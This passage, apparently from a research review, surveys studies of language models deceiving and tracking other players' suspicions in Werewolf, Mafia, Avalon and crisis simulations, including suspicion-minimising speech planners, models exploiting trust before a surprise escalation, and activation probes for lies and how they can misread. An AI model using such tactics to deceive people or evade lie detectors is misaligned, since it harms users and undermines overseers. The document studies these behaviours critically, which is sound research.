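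The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won 10, while the rest ended without a declared winner. Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. But at the end of the game, the villagers' own suspicion of the werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of the seer (54%) or the doctor (52%), who were on their side. The special roles attract suspicion because they hold back what they know. A werewolf in these games could do well by talking as plainly as a villager and letting the others suspect the seer.

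### How listeners weigh an accusation

Early models could sometimes talk a witness to a murder out of voting for the killer. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) tests models in a text game in which players search a locked house for a key while one of them, the killer, murders the others. After a murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. When GPT-3 Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, played the innocent players, witnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one. The prompt had told these witnesses who the killer was, so the discussion could only mislead them. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted for the killer.

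Discussion still helped the group, because witnesses could tell the others what they had seen. Groups of GPT-3 Curie players banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. More advanced models were generally better killers and were banished less often in 18 of 24 comparisons, though GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. O'Gara attributed the advantage to persuasion, since the more advanced killers murdered in front of witnesses about as often as less advanced ones but received fewer votes from players who had seen nothing. This explanation is plausible, but persuading players who have no evidence of their own is an easy test of deception.

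In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how listeners respond to single messages. They recorded 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark the 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then tested 40 open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, as listeners.

The method compares a listener's beliefs before and after one message. Suppose Dana, a werewolf, accuses Emil while Ben, a villager, listens. The model receives everything Ben knew before the accusation and rates Dana and Emil from −3 (almost certainly a villager) to +3 (almost certainly a wolf). It then receives the same history with the accusation and its own earlier ratings, and reports how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3. A shift of +1 for Emil means that Ben now suspects him more. Because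 the games are recorded, every model judges the same messages, and a change in its beliefs is easier to attribute to the message than a loss is.

A direct accusation made the accuser look more innocent and raised suspicion of the accused, on average by 0.98 when the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Among listeners who already trusted the accuser, Yang and colleagues found that suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 when the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf.

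This equality is less worrying than it sounds. Listeners cannot see roles, so two accusers they trust equally will have similar effects. Even a perfectly rational villager who mistook a wolf for a friend would believe the wolf's accusations. The problem is how much weight listeners give to any trusted player's opinion, since honest villagers are often only guessing.

Distrust separates the models more clearly. These are the average shifts when a wolf made the accusation:

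| Listener model and rating | Trusted wolf | Neutral | Distrusted wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters: suspicion of the accused | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 30 billion or more: suspicion of the accused | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Up to 4 billion parameters: suspicion of the wolf | −0.58 | −0.48 | −0.56 |
| 30 billion or more: suspicion of the wolf | −0.43 | −0.25 | +0.47 |

The smallest models became more suspicious of the accused even when they already thought the accuser was a wolf, and they also came to trust the accuser more. The largest models barely changed their suspicion of the accused and became more suspicious of the accusing wolf. They also became more suspicious of villagers they already distrusted when those villagers accused someone, so they were responding to their own distrust, which is sometimes mistaken.

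Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model its earlier ratings may have anchored its answers. Asking how far a rating should move may also prompt models to move it, which could partly explain the small models' response to distrusted wolves. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may be warier.

### When knowing who suspects you pays

The table of shifts shows when belief tracking would help a deceiver. Against the smallest models, accusing Emil helps Dana whether or not the listener trusts her. Accusing somebody works on all of these models, so an accurate estimate of how much the listener suspects her would only tell her how large the gain will be.

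Against the largest models, Dana's best move depends on what each listener thinks of her. If Ben trusts her, accusing Emil raises Ben's suspicion of him by a full point. If Ben already thinks she is a wolf, the accusation doesn't change his view of Emil and makes him more certain about her. In that case she does better to let Carla accuse Emil. She could still learn this from a response model that recognises hostile replies, but a rule that ignores the listener will now lose her votes.

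A high success rate against credulous targets is therefore weak evidence that the deceiver tracks beliefs. Turkey's fake command worked on nearly a third of its targets and required no knowledge of them, and witnesses played by GPT-3 Curie changed their votes after a simple denial. These results show weaknesses in Mistral-Small and GPT-3 Curie.

Patel's games and Ellawela's series with memory offer better evidence, because the targets had reason to be suspicious and often said so. Even in these games, the outcome depends on both the deceiver's skill and its listeners' mistakes. A more informative experiment would have the same deceiver face a credulous town and a wary one, and check whether its messages differed between the two or only its win rate did.

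None of these results shows a general-purpose model deceiving people. O'Gara put his game online and invited visitors to play against GPT-3.5, but he reported results only from games between models. Kao and colleagues mention an earlier Werewolf study that had agents and people play together, speaking in fixed turns, and compared their win rates. Most of the evidence from Diplomacy games still comes from CICERO, and people resisted about 89% of its attempts at persuasion.

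### Training a listener to ask what a suspect wants

If a deceiver needs to think about its target's beliefs, a target might defend itself by thinking about what the deceiver wants it to believe. Saad and colleagues trained a detector to do this using AVCORP, their Avalon corpus. The detector plays the investigator, a good player in a five-player game with two evil players. After each round, it fills in the same entries as the corpus's annotations, including what a strongly suspected player wants the investigator to believe, for example that a failed quest is too ambiguous to blame on anyone. It also explains every other player's behaviour twice, once assuming the player is good and once assuming the player is evil, and then names the players it thinks are evil.

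Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 generated games, first to imitate example reasoning and then with automatic scoring of its answers. They tested it on 25 other generated games and counted a game as solved only if the model's final answer named both evil players and nobody else. The best version solved 18 games (72%), while the original model solved 12 with the same prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, and picking two players at random would solve about 4.

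This is a large improvement for a small model, but reasoning about a suspect's wishes may not have caused it. No version of the detector left out only that reasoning, and the best one had also learned to label players' tactics, such as "reverse accusations" or "vague filler". The scoring never checked whether the detector was right about what a suspect wanted, only that it made no entries about the wishes of players it did not strongly suspect.

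Detectors improved most when the scoring rewarded correct judgements of who was good and who was evil. Those that learned only the reasoning, without tactic labels, solved 39% of games after imitation and 64% after practice with that scoring. An earlier scoring scheme mostly rewarded complete answers, and practice with it slightly lowered their success rate, to 33%. The training therefore mainly improved role inference. Writing about a suspect's aims may have helped the model reach better verdicts, or may just have been part of the format.

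The generated games may also contain clues that real liars don't leave. Language models wrote almost all the dialogue from assigned tactics, and some tactics, including reverse accusations and hard lying, were available only to evil players. A detector could learn to recognise how these models word those tactics instead of how to recognise deception.

Saad and colleagues tested the detector on 20 Avalon games played by people, in which it had to find two evil players among five candidates. Training raised the F-score of its round-by-round verdicts from about 0.45 to between 0.53 and 0.60, mainly because it missed fewer liars, so some of what it had learned carried over to human players. Its final verdicts did not reliably improve. The version that did best on generated games named the right pair in 7 of the 20 human games. The untrained model did so in 4 games with the same prompt and in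 8 with a prompt that left out the tactics.

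## Measuring whether agents know what other players believe

The simplest way to find out what a deceiver knows about the players it is fooling is to interrupt the game and ask. Win rates and lie counts don't measure this. After each speech, a researcher can ask a werewolf who suspects it, then ask the other players whether they suspect it. But a language model will answer almost any question, so the researcher also has to check whether its answers are accurate, consistent when the question is repeated, and related to what it does next.

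### Questions in the middle of a Mafia game

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) built a program that questions seven language-model agents about their beliefs while they play Mafia. After every public statement, it copies the conversation each surviving agent has seen, adds a question to the copy and records the answer. It does not add the question or answer to the conversation the agent uses for the rest of the game. Questions asked this way are called belief probes.

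Some of the probes test role inference. They ask the agent to guess each player's role and state a confidence from 0 to 100, or to rank the others from most to least suspicious. The program has the true roles, so it can score the guesses. Another probe tests belief tracking by asking the agent who trusts it and who suspects it. The game record doesn't contain the right answer, so Karpov and colleagues compare the agent's answer with what the other players report at the same moment. If Dana predicts that Ben suspects her, the program checks Ben's guess about Dana's role and counts him as suspecting her if he labels her mafia with a confidence of at least 50.

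The main results come from 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model. In the opening round, the innocent players answered "unknown" to 92% of the role questions. By the second round, they correctly identified the surviving mafia members in 62.5% of their assessments, up from 1.5%. They were also overconfident. In 722 assessments with a stated confidence of 80 or more, their average confidence was about 90%, but only 61% of the answers were correct. Confident answers were right 58% of the time in a second set of DeepSeek games and 49% of the time in a set played by GPT-4o mini.

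### How many players agents think suspect them

Karpov and colleagues collected 5,301 pairs, each matching one agent's prediction about another player with that player's own report. Across all pairs, agents made 1,105 predictions that the other player suspected them, while the other players reported suspicion only 420 times, a ratio of 2.63. Agents also overestimated suspicion in the second DeepSeek set, where the ratio was 1.53, and with GPT-4o mini, where it was 1.62.

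At least 685 of the 1,105 cases of suspicion that agents predicted (62%) were false alarms, because only 420 cases were real. The DeepSeek agents can therefore have been right about suspicion in at most 87% of pairs, while an agent that always answered "nobody suspects me" would have been right in 92%.

An agent that never expects suspicion makes a poor deceiver, while one that expects too much may still know whom to worry about. Suppose Ben is the only player who suspects Dana. If she predicts that Ben and Carla do, she overestimates the total by a factor of two but can still avoid provoking Ben. If she predicts that Carla and Emil do, she overestimates by the same factor but would be wary of the wrong players. Karpov and colleagues' published totals do not distinguish between these cases because they do not show how often a prediction was right about a particular player.

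Some of the overestimate may come from how the questions measure suspicion. An agent might say that Ben suspects it because he asked a pointed question, but Ben counts as suspicious only if he is willing to call the agent mafia with some confidence. Players answered "unknown" to nearly all the role questions in the opening round, so almost any prediction of suspicion then would count as wrong, even if the other player was uneasy.

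The more serious limitation is that Karpov and colleagues do not break the result down by role. Only the mafia members are trying to hide, so only their accuracy bears directly on whether deceivers track beliefs. The counts imply that two of the seven players are mafia. The analysis leaves out predictions about teammates, so at a full table the innocent players make 30 of the 40 predictions in each round of probes and dominate the figure. An innocent player who wrongly thinks everyone suspects him may just be reacting to the general mood of accusation. Mafia members may be better at these predictions than innocent players because they have more reason to care, or worse because they know that suspicion of them would be justified.

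### How far to trust the answers

To test whether agents give consistent answers, Karpov and colleagues asked the agent to rank its suspects five separate times at each of nine saved moments. The top suspect differed in 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment (47%).

Most of that disagreement arose when agents had little evidence. During introductions, 30 of 40 pairs (75%) disagreed. Players choosing at random among six others would disagree in 83% of pairs, so the agents were doing little more than guessing. At night, 12 of 20 pairs disagreed. None of the 30 pairs from discussions and votes disagreed, so the answers may be fairly stable once players have some evidence, but these pairs came from only three moments in the games, which is too few to be sure. The test covered only the ranking of suspects, so it is unknown whether agents would repeat their predictions about who suspects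 them.

Asking the probe questions doesn't seem to change the game much. In a randomised comparison of 240 games, the mafia won 84 of 120 games with probes and 89 of 120 without. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 15 points fewer wins with probes to 7 points more, so a moderate effect remains possible. There is little reason to expect one, since the probes run on copies. Karpov and colleagues also searched nearly 114,000 messages in the agents' own conversations for traces of the probes and found none.

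The link between answers and actions is stronger. Innocent players voted for the top suspect they had just reported in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with 23.5% for a random choice. Votes matched in 452 of 456 cases with GPT-4o mini, but in only 28 of 47 with DeepSeek. Gao and colleagues' Werewolf agents seldom acted in line with the role probabilities they received. Agents may follow their own suspicions more readily than probabilities they receive, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

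In individual games, an agent's stated beliefs can conflict with each other and with its vote. One agent, Bailey, ranked Gray as its top suspect while labelling Gray a villager with a confidence of 75, and then voted for Gray. Gray privately identified Logan as mafia and Bailey as a villager, but voted for Bailey. Asking only one of these questions would have given a researcher a misleading picture of what the agent "believed".

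Even if players' reported suspicions matched their votes perfectly, this would not show that the suspicions caused the votes, because both come from the same model reading the same conversation. For a deceiver, the important connection is between its estimate of who suspects it and what it says next. Karpov and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover this because it includes only innocent players and their votes.

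### Confidence about a secret that moves

In Mafia, the hidden facts are fixed when the game starts. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) studied a game in which a player creates the secret and can change it. In his variant of chess, one piece on each side is secretly royal, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. From its fourth turn, each side can silently transfer royal status to another of its pieces, and can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. On every turn, the model being tested chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The program logged every transfer, so Joshi could check the probabilities afterwards.

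Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of more than 50%, and it was right once. The other models did better, but most were still badly overconfident. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. With so few captures, only the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically reliable.

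Perhaps no method could have done well at this task, because the opponent was a simple chess program that transferred royal status at nearly random times. Even a tracker that Joshi built by hand did not reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. The models therefore failed mainly by giving confident estimates without the evidence to support them. Joshi measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On captures, Flash-Lite scored 0.145 and the even spread scored 0.020.

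Flash-Lite could still win without identifying the royal piece. In one game, it gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece turned out to be royal. Counting only wins would have suggested that Flash-Lite had found the secret. Similarly, a deceiver may mislead the other players with a story chosen for some other reason while being quite wrong about who believed it.

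Joshi asked models where a piece was, so his results concern their beliefs about the game, as role inference does. His setup could not test whether a model knew what its opponent believed, because the chess program held no beliefs about the model's royal piece. To test that, two models would have to play each other, and each would have to say where it thought the other was looking for its royal piece.

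In a side result, Joshi found that 89% of Flash-Lite's responses contained a valid move and a valid set of probabilities when he showed it single positions, compared with 61% in real games. Quizzing models outside a game may therefore be misleading, since a model that can follow a short story about who knows what may do less well 40 messages into an argument.

### When looking suspicious is the goal

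A player can vote well in ordinary Werewolf without knowing what the others want, by voting for whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. Voting on suspicion alone then fails, because a player who looks guilty may be a werewolf whom the villagers should remove or a Jester whom they must leave alone.

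Each game had ten agents, all running the same model: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Across 60 games with three models, the Jester won 55%, the villagers' side 37% and the werewolves 8%. To check whether the Jester caused the villagers' low win rate, Mittal replaced it with a villager in 11 games played by GPT-4.1. The villagers won all 11, compared with 35% of the matching games with a Jester.

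The villagers' perfect record in the 11 games without the Jester suggests that a villager can do very well in ordinary Werewolf by following suspicious cues, so winning as a villager may not demonstrate theory of mind. The record is weaker evidence about the werewolves, who won none of those games but have to manage other players' suspicions in either version.

GPT-4.1 werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of the games in the main experiment, so the Jester won and they lost. Their instructions had warned them that a suspicious-looking player might be the Jester. They also had good reason to be careful because a werewolf knows its partner, and so knows that any other suspect is either innocent or the Jester.

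Mittal reads this as a failure of multi-step theory of mind. The werewolves may also have been unable to recognise the Jester. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and guessed the hidden roles, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. But a werewolf can see that voting for a suspect is dangerous without being sure that the suspect is the Jester. Either way, the mistake concerns who a player is and what that player wants, not what the player believes. Mittal did not ask the agents about one another's beliefs during play, but suggests adding this.

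The Jester's deception is unusually hard because it needs different players to believe different things. It has to convince the villagers that it is a werewolf while keeping the real werewolves, who know it isn't one, from working out that it is the Jester. In half the games, Mittal let the Jester write lessons after each game and read them before the next. DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons dealt most often with how others would see the Jester, with 15% distinguishing looking like a werewolf from looking like a villager, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and none for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek's Jester also improved most, from 3 wins in 10 games to 7. Llama's rose from 4 to 6, and GPT-4.1's fell from 7 to 6.

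This is one of the few results that connect thinking about others' perceptions with success at deceiving them, but it is fragile. In a larger run of about 30 games per condition, with roles reshuffled each game, lessons raised GPT-4.1's win rate as the Jester from 62.5% to 93%, although few of its lessons in the main experiment had drawn that distinction. Mittal's program also classified the lessons by matching phrases, and an agent can write down a good lesson and then ignore it.

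### Predicting a rival and one's own reputation

Two-player strategy games allow a cleaner comparison of what a player announces, what it does and what its rival expects. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed itself and its rival, predicted the rival's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number from −95 to 1,000 that the models did not see.

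| Model | Action matched signal | Forecast within 50 points | Average forecast error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 66% | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 59% | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 51% | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points on the scale. This is lenient for conventional warfare, where a leader who announces artillery exchanges at the border (60) and then launches an all-out conventional war (100) still counts as matching its signal. Nuclear options are much further apart, so choosing the next one up from the announced action usually counts as a mismatch.

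Payne claims that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and then exploited it. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond what it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Some of this contrast comes from the uneven scale, and some from sorting turns by the action Claude took, because a group of unusually aggressive actions will contain many that exceeded their signals. Claude may still have followed the strategy Payne describes, but the percentages exaggerate the pattern.

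It is also unclear how much the signals could deceive anyone. Payne describes them in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but in his detailed account of the procedure, a rival sees a signal only on the following turn, alongside the action the sender took. If so, a false signal cannot mislead the rival about that action and can only affect the sender's reputation.

The forecasts are response models, since they predict what a rival will do. Payne does not compare them with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last action, so how much insight they required is unclear. Claude made the best forecasts and won the most games overall, and Payne cites this as evidence that the models' reasoning influenced their decisions. But the comparison covers only three models, and the pattern disappears in the games with deadlines, where GPT-5.2 beat Claude all three times.

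Some of the models' written reasoning goes further than predicting actions. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude explaining a sudden escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". Here Claude estimates what a rival believes about it and uses that estimate to time a surprise. This is the two-player equivalent of Dana working out how strongly Ben suspects her.

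GPT-5.2's most devastating surprise may not have required any estimate of what Gemini believed. After 18 mostly restrained turns, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a nuclear campaign against Gemini, which the simulation's random accident rule then turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 cites the approaching deadline, its lost territory and a nuclear attack it expected from Gemini, but not what Gemini expected of it. Its restraint had misled Gemini, but the reasons it gave could explain the attack without any plan to exploit that.

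Payne also asked the models how well their rivals could predict their moves and judge their credibility. The simulation recorded enough to check their answers, since each rival made a forecast and rated the model's credibility every turn. Payne reports the ratings each model received but never scores a model's estimate of them. Claude's remark about expected restraint could also have been checked against its rival's forecast on that turn.

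Without such a check, an agent's confident statement about its reputation is weak evidence that it knows what other players believe. Gemini wrote in one game that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", but the simulation had assigned it the role of a leader known for being unpredictable, so it may have been repeating its briefing.

### Detecting lies inside a model

Asking a model questions shows only what it writes in response. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then apply it to activations from new text.

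In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created a text version of the game in which language models play impostors and crewmates. Their LessWrong summary, also titled *Among Us*, reports that linear classifiers worked well on the game after training on a very simple dataset of factual questions that began by telling the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The training data included no impostors, so the models' activations in the game must have had something in common with those produced by plain instructions to lie.

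Lie detection need not involve the listener's beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. The detectors are not meant to catch deceptive intent or true statements that mislead. The paper treats a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once a pressure to say otherwise is removed, or if the model's training required learning it. All three criteria concern the speaker and the world.

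Such a detector compares what Dana says with what she believes. It could fire when she tells Ben "I'm a villager" even if she has no idea whether he will believe her, just as it could fire at the bettor who bluffs at a fixed rate. It could also miss cases where she does track his beliefs and misleads him with a true statement. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, evasive answers became more common under social pressure, and a detector of falsehoods would miss many of them.

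A detector for Dana's model of Ben would have to predict, from Dana's activations alone, what Ben currently believes. It should work whether Dana is honest or lying, and its output should change when Ben learns something. None of the three lie-detection studies tests for this.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a classifier trained to read what a model knows can instead learn what the model is supposed to say. In the paper's game, a model knows a secret that is either 0 or 1, and it should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu first trained a classifier to read the secret using only conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer are always the same. On conversations with rivals, the classifier scored 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always backwards.

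A classifier trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still represented the truth. The first classifier had learned to read the prescribed answer instead, which made it look as if the model had stopped representing the truth or had hidden it.

A classifier for listeners' beliefs would face the same problem. For most of a Werewolf game, Ben has heard what Dana has heard, so a classifier trained to find Ben's beliefs in her activations might instead detect what she knows about the conversation. The training examples would have to include moments when Ben's beliefs differ from Dana's knowledge, such as when his connection drops during Carla's accusation. Even a successful classifier would show only that Dana's activations contain information about Ben's beliefs. To find out whether she uses it, a researcher would have to alter that part of her activations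 and see whether she spoke to Ben differently.

### Linking accuracy to success

If deception depends on tracking beliefs, deceivers that judge other players' suspicions more accurately should survive longer and win more often. Karpov and colleagues, Joshi, Mittal and Payne all measured one side of this relationship, but none compared a deceiver's accuracy about others' beliefs with its success game by game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso rate deceiving and detecting separately in *Among Us*, and their summary suggests that the most advanced models win more because they are better at deceiving. But the deception rating measures how well an impostor does, not what it knows about the crew.

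The nearest result concerns a personality trait. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from compliant to persuasive, then assigned them roles in Werewolf. Werewolves from the compliant end won 45% of their games in two line-ups of 20 games each, while those from the persuasive end won 10% in two other line-ups. He, Huang and colleagues suggest that compliant models blend in and persuasive ones attract scrutiny.

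Villagers and their allies identified roles correctly 72–73% of the time in the line-ups where werewolves won least, and 47–54% of the time in those where werewolves won most. These figures don't measure what the werewolves themselves believed. A werewolf with a quiet style could go undetected without knowing who suspects it. The line-ups also changed which models played the villagers, so weaker opponents may explain some of the difference.

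A direct comparison of prediction accuracy with winning could also mislead. Suppose Dana, a werewolf, plays so quietly that nobody suspects her. She predicts this correctly and wins. In another game, half the table suspects her, she misjudges which half, and she loses. Across many such games, accuracy would go with winning even if her predictions never affected what she said, because suspicions are easier to predict when nobody suspects her. A researcher would therefore have to compare moments at which equally many players suspected the werewolf, and only in games played by the same model, to rule out general ability. Karpov and colleagues' recordings contain the predictions, reports, roles and votes that this comparison needs.

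## Experiments that give agents a model of other players' beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model of other players' beliefs helps an agent deceive by adding the model and changing nothing else. The experiments so far come close to this, but most also added something else, such as a search through possible statements. Several gave the agent only a better estimate of who holds which role, which is of limited use to a werewolf because it already knows who the werewolves are.

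### An agent that plans around suspicion

In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave an agent an explicit estimate of who suspects whom. The agent plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night, three rounds of discussion and one vote. Their version has one werewolf and four villagers with special powers, some of whom can swap players' cards during the night. The village wins if the werewolf gets the most votes or ties for the most.

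A language model first reduces every statement to simple claims such as "Ben suspects Emil". There are seven kinds of claim: supporting a player, suspecting a player, or accusing a player of holding one of the five roles. A small neural network then uses all the claims so far to fill in a matrix *B*, where *B*[*j*, *i*] is the probability that player *j* believes player *i* is the werewolf. Each row adds up to 1. The agent's own column estimates how strongly each player suspects it.

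To train the network, the researchers had language models play 5,300 games and asked every player after each speech whom they suspected. If a player named two suspects, each received a weight of 0.5. If a player named nobody, the weight was spread evenly across the players.

When the agent, player *i*, has to speak, it adds a possible statement to the record, runs the network again and calculates:

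total suspicion = sum of *B*[*j*, *i*] over all other players *j*

It chooses the statement with the lowest total. Suppose Dana is the werewolf and the others are Ben, Carla and Emil. With invented numbers, the network might predict this:

| Dana's statement | Ben's suspicion of Dana | Carla's | Emil's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Accuse Emil | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
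| Suspect Ben | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Support Carla | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

Accusing Emil would please Carla but turn Emil against Dana, so Dana supports Carla. A language model then writes the speech.

The real agent has many more options. Each statement can contain up to three claims about any of the five players, along with one of eight facial expressions and one of eight tones of voice, which the agent displays as text labels. That gives 64 × (1 + 35 + 35² + 35³), or about 2.8 million combinations. The agent evaluates at most 500 of them using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that samples more often from options similar to those that have scored well.

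Minimising total suspicion does not always improve the chance of winning. Suppose one statement would leave Ben 95% sure about Dana and the other two voters at 5% each, for a total of 1.05. Another would leave all three at 34%, with the rest of their suspicion split evenly between two other players, for a total of 1.02. The agent would choose the second statement, even though it narrowly makes Dana everybody's top suspect and could lead to three votes against her instead of one.

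The network also takes only the public record as input. That record doesn't show that the seer has looked at Dana's card, and if Ben's connection dropped during an accusation, the network would still treat him as having heard it. It therefore predicts what a typical listener would think after the conversation. Still, unlike CICERO's planner, it estimates how much each player suspects the agent and chooses words to lower that suspicion.

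### How much the werewolf gained

The researchers ran 400 games, randomly assigning one of five kinds of agent to each of the five seats. Two of these were MultiMind and ReAct, a plain agent that reads the conversation, reasons and replies. The other three came from *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

One of these three agents, called "Belief", writes down a guess about every player's role before it speaks. Its name makes it sound like a natural comparison for a belief tracker, but it doesn't model what the other players think. The two "instructed" agents also guess roles, then choose one of six tactics: evidence, accusation or defence, each in an honest or a deceptive form. A language model chooses the tactic in the LLM-instructed agent, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) chooses it in the RL-instructed agent.

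| Agent | Games as werewolf | Win rate as werewolf | Average votes received as werewolf | Win rate as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 79 | 58.2% | 1.29 | 33.0% |
| Belief | 66 | 59.1% | 1.44 | 35.6% |
| LLM-instructed | 82 | 67.1% | 1.20 | 35.9% |
| RL-instructed | 87 | 57.5% | 1.32 | 37.2% |
| MultiMind | 86 | 70.9% | 1.05 | 44.4% |

MultiMind did best in every column, but the werewolf results come from fewer than 90 games per agent. Its lead over the plain agent is 12.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27. The LLM-instructed agent, which has no model of suspicion, would have matched MultiMind with three more wins.

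The gain as a villager is more convincing because it comes from about four times as many appearances. Villagers also benefit from looking innocent, so the same planner helps both honest players and liars.

The werewolf's games are also odd because the researchers used Jin and colleagues' "hard" setting, in which the robber takes the werewolf's card during the night. If the scoring follows the final cards, a werewolf win goes to the robber, while the original werewolf may spend the day hiding on behalf of a side it is no longer on.

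Role inference alone did little in Jin and colleagues' tests. When they placed one agent at a table of Belief agents running on Google's Gemini, the plain agent and the Belief agent each won 40% of their games. Agents that chose a tactic did better, with the LLM-instructed agent winning 62% and the RL-instructed agent 70%.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why. They studied a game with two werewolves and a robber, who may secretly swap cards with one of the werewolves before everyone votes. Let α be the probability the werewolves give to the robber having left the cards alone. For α between a quarter and a half, Jin and colleagues' equilibrium gives the robber an expected payoff, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, of:

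payoff = 1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

This is −1 when α is a quarter, 0.25 when it is a third and 1 when it is a half. The formula depends on what the werewolves believe about the robber's move, not on the move itself, and the robber does best by leaving them at even odds. To follow this strategy, an agent would need to estimate α, a belief that others hold about it. The agents Jin and colleagues later built estimate only roles.

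### Search and belief model arrived together

MultiMind adds a suspicion network to the plain agent and also compares hundreds of candidate statements before speaking. Drafting many statements and discarding the bad ones might improve an agent even if it scored them differently.

In follow-up experiments, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which 500 possibilities to examine, playing 50 games as werewolf against ReAct with each. Tree search won 42 games, breadth-first search 40, random sampling 38 and depth-first search 34. Most of these differences are a few games, and all four versions used the suspicion network, so the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the search.

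The researchers also replaced the network with Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked it for each player's suspicions. With 200 search steps, the Gemini version won 39 of 50 games as werewolf and the network version won 38. Gemini took over ten minutes to plan a statement, while the network took about four seconds. A general-purpose language model can apparently supply estimates about as useful as those of a purpose-built network. The researchers compared versions of the network only by their prediction loss, a general measure of error. Nobody scored either set of estimates against what the players thought in a way that would show, for example, how often the agent knew who its main accuser was.

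Eight volunteers then played ten games each, with four AI players drawn from the same five kinds. For these games, the researchers retrained the network on recordings of people playing. MultiMind received 0.19 votes per game from the human player, compared with 0.22 for the RL-instructed agent and 0.32 for ReAct. Each kind of agent appeared in about 64 games on average, so these rates amount to roughly 12, 14 and 20 votes. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games and the RL-instructed agent 40.6%. The results are not split by role, and with one werewolf among five players, MultiMind would have been the werewolf in only about a dozen of these games. The volunteers found MultiMind a little less suspicious, but this is weak evidence that it deceived them better.

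### Imagining the listeners

Prompts alone can also get an agent to consider its listeners' reactions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGPT and Claude 2 in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*. Their method, ReCon, has the agent guess everyone's role, think privately and draft a statement. The agent then asks itself how the good and evil roles would each react to the draft, and rewrites it.

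Wang and colleagues call guessing other players' roles a first-order change of perspective, though it is still role inference. Having the agent imagine how others would react to its draft is closer to belief tracking. This is limited, because the agent imagines what each role would think rather than what a particular player thinks, and it starts over with each new draft.

The benefit is clearest when an agent plays Merlin, the good player in Avalon who knows which players are evil. An agent without ReCon objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team included an evil player. The ReCon agent expressed doubts about the team without revealing how it knew.

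The researchers removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. For the good side, both the role guesses and the imagined reactions noticeably improved the win rate. For the evil side, the rewriting stage as a whole mattered more than either. That stage includes the imagined reactions, but it also lets the agent reread its own words. An evil player that catches a slip on rereading, such as a mention of its partner, will do better whether or not it imagines anyone's reaction.

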